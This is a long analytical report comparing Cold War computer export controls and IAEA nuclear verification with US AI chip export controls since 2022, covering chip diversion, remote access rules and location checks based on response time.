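### Futile limits or a concession to trade?

The computer industry argued that governments could no longer control access to supercomputers. The American Electronics Association compared building one from mid-range workstations to using "a Lego set". An executive at Sun complained that long licence reviews held up products with an average life of only 18 months. The pro-trade Council on Competitiveness estimated that American companies lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the controls, though it had an obvious interest in a high figure.

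Advocates of non-proliferation thought that the Clinton administration had given up useful controls to help exporters. The industry had lobbied hard during the 1992 election campaign and in Clinton's first year. Export licences approved for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, mainly because far fewer sales needed one. GAO also found that Russia, China and India could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign manufacturers that faced no similar restrictions. The computers these countries made themselves were few and generally inferior. The Commerce Department replied that looking only at foreign manufacturers was a Cold War habit, because buyers in a global market had other ways to get the technology.

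The computer industry and supporters of export controls disagreed about the Indian case. Cray applied in 1990 to sell India another supercomputer, but the deal collapsed in 1993 after a long licence review. By then India had its own machine, which competed with Cray's, so the industry considered the delay self-defeating. Supporters of controls replied that the delay had slowed India's covert nuclear weapons work, and that Cray had not lost a sale to a foreign rival because India could not buy an equivalent machine elsewhere. Neither argument can be settled without evidence of what Indian weapons scientists would have done with the Cray.

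An Energy Department study in June 1998 suggested that a computer's speed was a poor measure of the danger it posed. According to GAO, the study found that the value of a fast computer to a weapons programme depended on the complexity of the weapon and, above all, on data from nuclear tests. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned further testing. Because India and Pakistan had just tested weapons, they could make better use of computers rated at only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. A country starting a nuclear programme could design a simple bomb on a personal computer.

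The industry's case is convincing for mid-range machines, which anyone could upgrade or link together. It is a weaker argument against reviewing buyers, since a review could have stopped the sale to Chelyabinsk-70 even if it could not have kept fast computers out of Russia forever.

### The new unit of 2006

After 1998 the government raised the limits several times, and in 2000 it stopped setting separate limits for civilian and military buyers. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Even the slowest of these ran at three times the 2,000 MTOPS threshold at which Congress had originally required notification. The industry wanted Congress to repeal the 1997 requirements, but in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep them.

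In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. This measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, the high-precision arithmetic common in scientific simulation. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, based on trillions of these operations per second. The United States adopted the measure in 2006. McLoughlin and Fergusson noted that the change might need approval from Congress, because the 1997 law had set its reporting requirements in MTOPS.

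The new unit focused on the arithmetic that weapons designers use. But it still measured the theoretical maximum speed of a computer as sold, and a buyer could link several permitted machines after delivery.

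## The search for undeclared nuclear sites since 1991

The IAEA learned the extent of Iraq's secret programme only after the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that could help make a nuclear weapon. It also sent IAEA inspectors to check, with much stronger rights than an ordinary safeguards agreement gave them.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

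Before the war, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. Thorne (1992), who led one of the 1991 inspections, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that they saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which occupied little more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings at the site, Iraqi scientists had been researching two ways to enrich uranium, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90%.

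The first team arrived in May 1991 and quickly found most of the declared material. Iraqi staff had moved some highly enriched reactor fuel during the bombing and buried it in farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where. Someone had stripped the other buildings of equipment and, in places, wrecked them further after the air raids. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose.

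Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. Veterans of America's wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and it became clear that Iraq had been building calutrons. The discs were the calutrons' magnets, which bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve, so an operator can collect it separately. Iraqi guards twice refused to let the second team into sites where the equipment was hidden. The second time, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back gate. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles.

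On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. It also had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some imported and some extracted while making phosphate fertiliser. The secret programme ran on this uranium, so the accounts for the declared stock had been correct. Designing the weapon needed hardly any nuclear material. In September inspectors acting on an intelligence tip found the design team's documents in two buildings in central Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for four days to make them give the papers back.

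Iraq also misused a plant that inspectors knew well. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) describes how Iraqi scientists secretly made uranium fuel, irradiated it in an inspected reactor at Tuwaitha and extracted plutonium from it. They obtained only about six grams, but the accounts for the reactor's declared fuel would have balanced even if they had made more. Iraq also started a crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. The IAEA concluded in 1995 that war damage had stopped this before Iraq diverted any fuel. Inspectors came only every six months, so they might have discovered a diversion too late.

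### Wider declarations and wider access

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, began by making better use of existing agreements. In 1992 it confirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared sites. It also asked states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Under the old rule, they could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

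The Additional Protocol, based on a model agreed in 1997, went further. States that accept it must declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and research on nuclear fuel even if it involves no nuclear material. They must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Under these rules Iraq would have had to account for the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha. Iraq could have lied, but inspectors would have had a specific statement to check.

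Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They can also request access to places elsewhere, for example to take samples or resolve an inconsistency. The Protocol limits this access. Inspectors should normally ask the state for an explanation first, and the state may cover commercially or militarily sensitive equipment during the visit. More than 140 countries now have an Additional Protocol in force, but states can refuse to sign one.

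### How a particle reveals enrichment

In the 1990s inspectors also began taking environmental samples. They wipe walls, ducts and equipment with small cotton cloths and send these to specialised laboratories.

The method works because enrichment plants always leak a little. Most plants enrich uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. When some escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms particles that settle on nearby surfaces. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs a few trillionths of a gram, but a mass spectrometer can measure the share of uranium-235 in it. Technicians measure particles one at a time, because one highly enriched particle among thousands of natural ones would barely change the average. If an operator says a plant has never enriched uranium above 5%, and a particle from it is enriched to 60%, inspectors know something is wrong.

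In 2003, inspectors found highly enriched uranium in samples from Iran. Iran denied having made any and said the particles had come with second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Samples from Pakistan, where the parts originated, later largely supported this explanation. In early 2023, inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% at an Iranian plant that was supposed to stop at 60%, which Iran blamed on a brief fluctuation. A particle can show that enrichment to a certain level has occurred, but not how much uranium someone enriched, or why.

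### Satellites, tips and the state as a whole

Companies began selling high-resolution satellite images around 2000, which allowed the IAEA to look at a site without asking either the host country or a friendly government. Analysts can see new buildings, roads and vehicles in the images, but not what is inside the buildings, and they have to know roughly where to look.

Spy agencies are better placed to find suspicious sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that the IAEA relies on them for voluntary tips, which it combines with its own limited information. But governments can be mistaken or selective in what they pass on, so their tips need to be checked. In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors went back, found no evidence of this, and established that documents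 describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries, but the United States invaded anyway.

The IAEA's analysts also now assess each state as a whole rather than judging each plant separately. They work out how the state could obtain material for a bomb, then compare its declarations with trade records, samples, scientific papers and satellite images. If the state has an Additional Protocol and the evidence matches its declarations, the agency can conclude that *all* the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Otherwise it can usually draw this conclusion only about the material the state declared. Russia and some other members have complained that such judgments leave too much room for political bias.

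The same study finds no known major failure of safeguards in states that also apply the Additional Protocol, but governments with something to hide are less likely to accept it or to keep to it.

### Natanz and Fordow

An Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the nuclear site at Natanz at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002. It is still unclear how the group got its information. American intelligence agencies were reportedly already watching the site. The exiles described Natanz as a fuel production plant. That December, independent American analysts used commercial satellite images to identify it as a centrifuge enrichment plant.

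When IAEA officials visited in February 2003, they found more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant and underground halls intended for some 50,000. Construction had begun about two years earlier, and the exiles had exposed the plant before it had enriched any uranium. Iran had kept to the old 180-day rule, so it was not yet required to declare the buildings. But it had committed violations at a workshop in Tehran, where it tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium and kept inspectors from taking samples for months while it renovated the premises. The inspectors' cloths still picked up particles of enriched uranium. Iran then admitted to centrifuge work that had gone unnoticed for 18 years.

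American, British and French intelligence agencies found the next plant, Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom. They had followed the project for several years before President Obama and the British and French leaders announced it on 25 September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about it four days earlier, probably because it had realised that the plant had been discovered. Inspectors arrived in October. Fordow began enriching uranium only at the end of 2011, so this plant, too, was found before it was in use.

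The IAEA later obtained commercial satellite images that showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Anyone could have bought the images at the time, but nobody without other information had much reason to study tunnels in that mountain. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, so inspectors had little right to look for such a site.

### North Korea's plutonium and its centrifuges

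In 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration under safeguards. It reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel once, in 1990. Inspectors took swipes from the equipment and samples of the waste.

The americium in a plutonium sample shows how long ago the plutonium was chemically separated. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again as one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into it at about 5% a year. The ages of the North Korean samples indicated at least three separations between 1989 and 1991, and the waste did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

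The samples proved that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA thought it might find out from two suspected waste stores that American satellite photographs had revealed, and in February 1993 it requested a special inspection of them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

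Outsiders have had much less evidence to work from when looking for enrichment sites. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at its Yongbyon complex. Satellites had photographed Yongbyon for decades, but no outsider had publicly identified the hall before his visit. Inspectors had not been in the country since North Korea expelled them in 2009.

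Since then the IAEA has watched mainly by satellite. It believes that North Korea also enriches uranium at Kangson, near the capital. In June 2025 it reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled the one at Kangson (UN News, 2025). In November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, announced another extension at Yongbyon, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported that work had begun in mid-September and that the outside was finished by late October. The agency followed the construction closely, but it cannot count the centrifuges inside or measure what they produce.

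### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had not cooperated over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

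By June 2025, Iran had accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the rest is an estimate from operating records. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency has missed every monthly check of this material since the attacks, so the much-quoted figure of 440 kilograms may no longer be accurate.

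The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. It is much harder to tell whether Iran could enrich the remaining stock elsewhere. By the standard formula for enrichment work, raising uranium from 60% to 90% takes only 1–2% of the effort needed to reach 90% from natural uranium, so a small plant would be enough. Iran may well have the centrifuges for one. Since February 2021 the agency has had no access to the workshops that make them, and in 2022 Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment. The IAEA (2025) says it will not be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made in that period. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that Grossi had seen no sign by October 2026 that Iran had tried to repair the bombed plants, but this is only weak evidence that Iran has no undiscovered plant.

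Satellite images have helped only a little. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic in images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. It could not tell from the images whether the vehicles were carrying uranium, and Iran refused its request to inspect the tunnels. The agency also does not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnels, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

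Agreements with Iran have not restored access either. In September 2025 Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In mid-June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum to end the war and negotiate for 60 days about the nuclear programme. It said that they would agree on how to dispose of the enriched stock, at a minimum by diluting it on site "under the supervision of the IAEA", as JNS's *Grossi* (2026) quotes it. President Trump claimed to have secured "100% inspection", which Iranian officials denied. According to Tastan Sevinc (2026), Grossi argued that supervision was impossible without inspection and said that the first step must be access to the material.

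That step never came, and by early September the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and that Iran had hit American targets in Jordan. The IAEA's Board then voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Al-Monitor (2026) names Russia, China and Niger as the three opponents. The Board had found Iran in violation fifteen months earlier. A statement on the UK government (2026) website explains that the Board had repeatedly put off reporting Iran to give it time to change course. In 1991 the Board found Iraq in violation and reported it in the same resolution, but Iraq had just lost a war and had few defenders.

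In November the IAEA told its members that it could not determine whether Iran had diverted any of its declared material. Since the June 2025 war, inspectors had visited only one Iranian site, Bushehr, a nuclear power station that runs on Russian fuel. They went there in September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learned confidential. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany called this "stonewalling" and saw no technical obstacle to inspections. *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections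 without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that at the end of November Iran's nuclear chief still insisted that the agency could not demand inspections unless it condemned the attacks.

Iran has an obvious interest in hiding its uranium, whatever it plans to do with it, but it also genuinely fears attack. If inspectors recorded which tunnel held the uranium and the information leaked, an air force could use it to target the tunnel. Vaynman and Volpe describe a trade-off between catching cheats and exposing the host's secrets, which is much harsher when other governments have already bombed the sites.

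### Saudi Arabia and declared sites

In 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia were planning a civil nuclear agreement that would not require an Additional Protocol. Their proposed inspection terms, which Reuters saw and The Jerusalem Post published, would let inspectors into any part of a declared site at the same short notice as the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia promises that any enrichment will take place at a covered site, but the terms would give inspectors no comparable right to look for it at undeclared sites.

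Grossi called the arrangement "very satisfactory", though he was also a candidate for UN secretary-general and needed American support. In Iraq, the terms would have given inspectors access to every building at Tuwaitha, a real improvement on the rules of the 1980s, but not to Tarmiya. In November the agreement still needed American lawmakers' approval, and critics objected that it did not forbid enrichment. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does, so the lack of access to other sites seems a serious weakness.

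Nuclear verification required more than measuring material at declared plants. Intelligence agencies and exiles pointed to Natanz and Fordow, legal agreements gave inspectors access, and particles collected on cloth wipes showed that statements about past work were false. Each method made up for weaknesses in the others, but intelligence and satellites could not replace inspectors when North Korea and Iran shut them out.

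## AI chip exports since 2022: diversion and remote access

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues these licences, judges each sale before the goods leave, as CoCom's members did. But the United States has no equivalent committee of allies and negotiates separately with the Netherlands, Japan and others. It also claims control over foreign products made with American technology.

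### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips.

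Nvidia's A100 reached both the processing and link-speed thresholds. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at 600 GB/s. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same TPP but links of only 400 GB/s. The H800 was a version of the H100 with similarly reduced link speeds.

Slower links matter most in training, when thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert who thought a Chinese firm might need 3,000 H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That ratio seems high as a general rule, because the two chips calculate equally fast and engineers can reorganise the work to move less data. Chinese firms evidently thought the weaker chips worth having, since they ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024.

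The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule that October. It dropped the test of link speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this limit, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones and sold them together. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

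| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Not covered |

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule. A second band of lighter controls began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside both criteria. It was much slower than an H100 at arithmetic but could read its memory faster, which made it useful for running trained models. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 but reversed the decision by August, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese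 minerals.

The MTOPS limits of the 1990s failed mainly because ordinary computers became powerful enough to exceed them. With AI chips, one manufacturer could design a product to fall just below the limit.

### Country tiers and licensed sales

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to some 40 countries besides China, including several whose chip imports had suddenly surged. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips worldwide. The United States and 18 close partners formed the top tier and faced few limits. Most other countries could each import chips with a combined TPP of about 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to some 50,000 H100s, although approved companies could exceed this. Countries in the bottom tier, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. According to Sandler,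 Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions.

Exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal also removed a control on exporting model weights.

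Meanwhile the administration reopened part of the Chinese market. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

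As written, these conditions are stricter than those for most computers in the 1990s, but the tests show only what a chip can do. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that the head of the Bureau pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

China was reluctant to import the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import permits, and that the two companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so only Chinese officials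 were keeping these chips out of mainland data centres. In November Nvidia announced, without explanation, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter.

In early December 2026, then, the main American rules were these:

- *Sales to China*: an exporter could apply to sell H200s, although Nvidia no longer shipped them. Officials presumed that they would refuse anything more powerful.
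- *Sales to Chinese companies elsewhere*: these needed a licence in any country, and officials presumed that they would refuse it.
- *Sales to countries with a high risk of diversion*: the list of about 40 countries now also included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters did not need a licence in these five.
- *Sales to data centres with Chinese customers*: these needed a licence if the data centre rented out more than a set amount of compute to them.

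### Diversion

A smuggler can carry a few chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each in luggage, but larger quantities usually travel as complete servers with ordinary commercial paperwork. A company in Singapore or Malaysia, for example, might order servers for its own data centre and then sell them to a second company, which ships them to China. Front companies worked in much the same way under CoCom. American officials cited by Lind and Mastanduno estimate that a buyer can set up a shell company in days but that exposing it may take years.

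Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Investigative journalists traced about $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China during the early months of the second Trump administration. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be roughly 33,000 chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that the median is a rough guide at best.

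An audit of the world's chips could miss a large smuggling trade, much as the accounts of a large reprocessing plant could miss the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium. Epoch AI's count leaves 4.5 million frontier chips without a known owner, about 30 times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number smuggled. Most of those chips presumably belong to lawful owners who have no reason to publish what they bought.

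Court cases provide a minimum estimate of chip diversion. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. Other investigations involve much larger buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. Even if these allegations were proven, they would reveal little about how many similar companies have not been investigated.

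The American government has few inspectors to check where exported chips end up. For years the Bureau had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes several of the main suspected diversion routes. That officer also had to check goods unrelated to AI. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can visit a data centre and establish whether it still has the chips it bought, but a visit two years after delivery could come long after the chips had left. As a result, the government relies heavily on exporters to investigate their own customers, as it did when Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian weapons laboratory.

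### Remote access

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing any. It can, for instance, rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia, upload its data and download the trained model. The chips stay where the licence allows, and their serial numbers match the records.

Remote access was difficult to control under export law, which regulates the movement of goods, software and knowledge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had long advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations, since the provider sends the user none of these things. From October 2023 an exporter could not send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not specify whether renting counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)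 reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips, and that new data centres there served customers in China. Many companies believed this was legal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of compute to a company based in China or another restricted country. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. A data centre that later takes on such a customer needs permission to continue, and those already serving one had 90 days to get a licence.

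The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that about 750 H100s have a combined maximum of 12 million TPP. At the speed and efficiency assumed earlier, they would take almost three years to train GPT-4. The 12 million TPP limit is therefore low enough to catch a customer training a near-frontier model at a single site.

But a customer could divide its work among several sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to a group of linked ones that share resources or workloads. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites would have 14,000 chips and stay below the limit at every site. If it trained one model across all of them, the sites would count as linked and the total would be far over the limit, but each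 operator would know only about its own share. The company could run copies of a finished model without connecting the sites.

The operator also has to know who its customers are. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. An honest operator can usually identify a large tenant, but it is harder to discover that a tenant in Singapore is passing its computing time on to someone else, because the rented chips behave the same whoever sends the instructions.

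The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems run on the same kinds of chips as other AI, so to police the exemption the Bureau would have to know what a customer was computing. The engineers at Soviet computer centres found this hard to establish in the 1970s.

The Bureau maintains that its 2023 rule had always prohibited large-scale renting to Chinese companies, but few in the industry had read it that way. The law firm WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A court might therefore ask whether the Bureau had the power to issue the November rule. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip bills before Congress in December, includes provisions against remote access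 from China and would give the restrictions a firmer legal basis. It would also block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

### Locating a chip by its response time

A chip could help to reveal its own diversion by answering messages from a trusted server. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance:

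*Maximum distance = ½ × speed of light × response time*

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of response time allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, which reduces the limit to roughly 100 kilometres.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, because no signal travels faster than light. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer, or at least 26 over ordinary fibre. Leaving a relay in Singapore would not help a smuggler, because the message would still have to go to Shenzhen and back.

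A slow answer proves much less, because the network might be congested or might send messages by an indirect route, and the chip itself needs time to sign. A chip that does not answer may be in China, in a warehouse or switched off. The check is therefore most useful for letting honest owners show that their chips are still in place. Inspectors could then concentrate on the chips that did not answer.

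Location checks based on response time are also limited by geography. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply from the chip within a millisecond to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could use up most of that time. The method also depends on keeping the chip's key secret. If someone extracted the key, a cheap device in Singapore could answer in the chip's place. Even a perfect location check would not address remote access, because a chip can be rented to users elsewhere without leaving its approved location.

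Chipmakers have objected to making such checks compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, reportedly disagreed in private. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsored the bill, says the company's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster had nothing in writing.

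Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account more plausible. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December the company announced it would require foreign "neoclouds", firms whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track where processors are for American government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, though it does not prove that a location check could withstand a determined smuggler.

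Chip makers also fear losing customers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, compares the bills with the strict satellite controls he voted for in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded to those controls by building satellites without American parts. Lind and Mastanduno use the same example and report that the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005.

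China objects on security grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and referred to American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A check that reports only a response time would not let anyone disable the chip, but a Chinese buyer would find it hard to verify that a foreign chip contained such a check and not a switch for disabling it. The objection matters less for chips in Singapore or Malaysia, where the main purpose of the check is to show that the chips have not gone to China.

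The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require response-time checks. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but the department could choose regular inspections or inventories instead. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that operators could prepare for predictable inspections by moving incriminating equipment. An operator who had diverted chips would instead need to borrow replacements for the day, because the inspector would be looking for chips that should be there. Surprise visits, or asking each chip to sign a message on the spot, would make this harder.

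By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the bill, although it has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

### Three lessons from CoCom

Lind and Mastanduno expect the chip controls to weaken over time, based on three lessons from CoCom. The first is that controls spread. A government starts with a short list of military technologies, then adds to it as officials find that civilian industry supports the armed forces, a foreign crisis creates demands for punishment, and politicians compete to look tough. As the list grows, it becomes harder to enforce and allies lose more by following it.

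The record since 2022 only partly supports the first lesson. The United States has added chips, memory, equipment and countries to its controls, and in November 2026 it added computing services. But it also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, allowed H20 exports again after a few months and opened the way for H200 exports. Lind and Mastanduno themselves note that the H20 became leverage in trade talks. American policy has moved back and forth more than the lesson suggests, which makes it hard for allies to plan.

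The second lesson is that determined buyers get around controls. Lind and Mastanduno think China is better placed than the Soviet Union was, because its companies can absorb and improve on what they obtain. Their best-known example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model rivalled leading American ones in January 2025 despite using fewer and weaker chips. R1 is strong evidence of Chinese skill but weaker evidence that controls are futile, because DeepSeek trained with H800s, which the 2022 rule had allowed Nvidia to sell. The fact that Chinese companies increasingly rented chips abroad also suggests that the controls had an effect, since companies with enough chips at home would have had less reason to send their work to Malaysia.

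Their third lesson is that even close allies quarrel over export controls. CoCom's members shared a nearby military threat and traded little with the Soviet bloc, yet they quarreled over a gas pipeline. China is a leading trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. The United States now negotiates with each government in turn, and Chinese firms have used the delays to stockpile chipmaking machines before the allied controls took effect. The Match Act would add to the strain because, after a period of negotiation with allies, the United States would impose its controls on their companies anyway.

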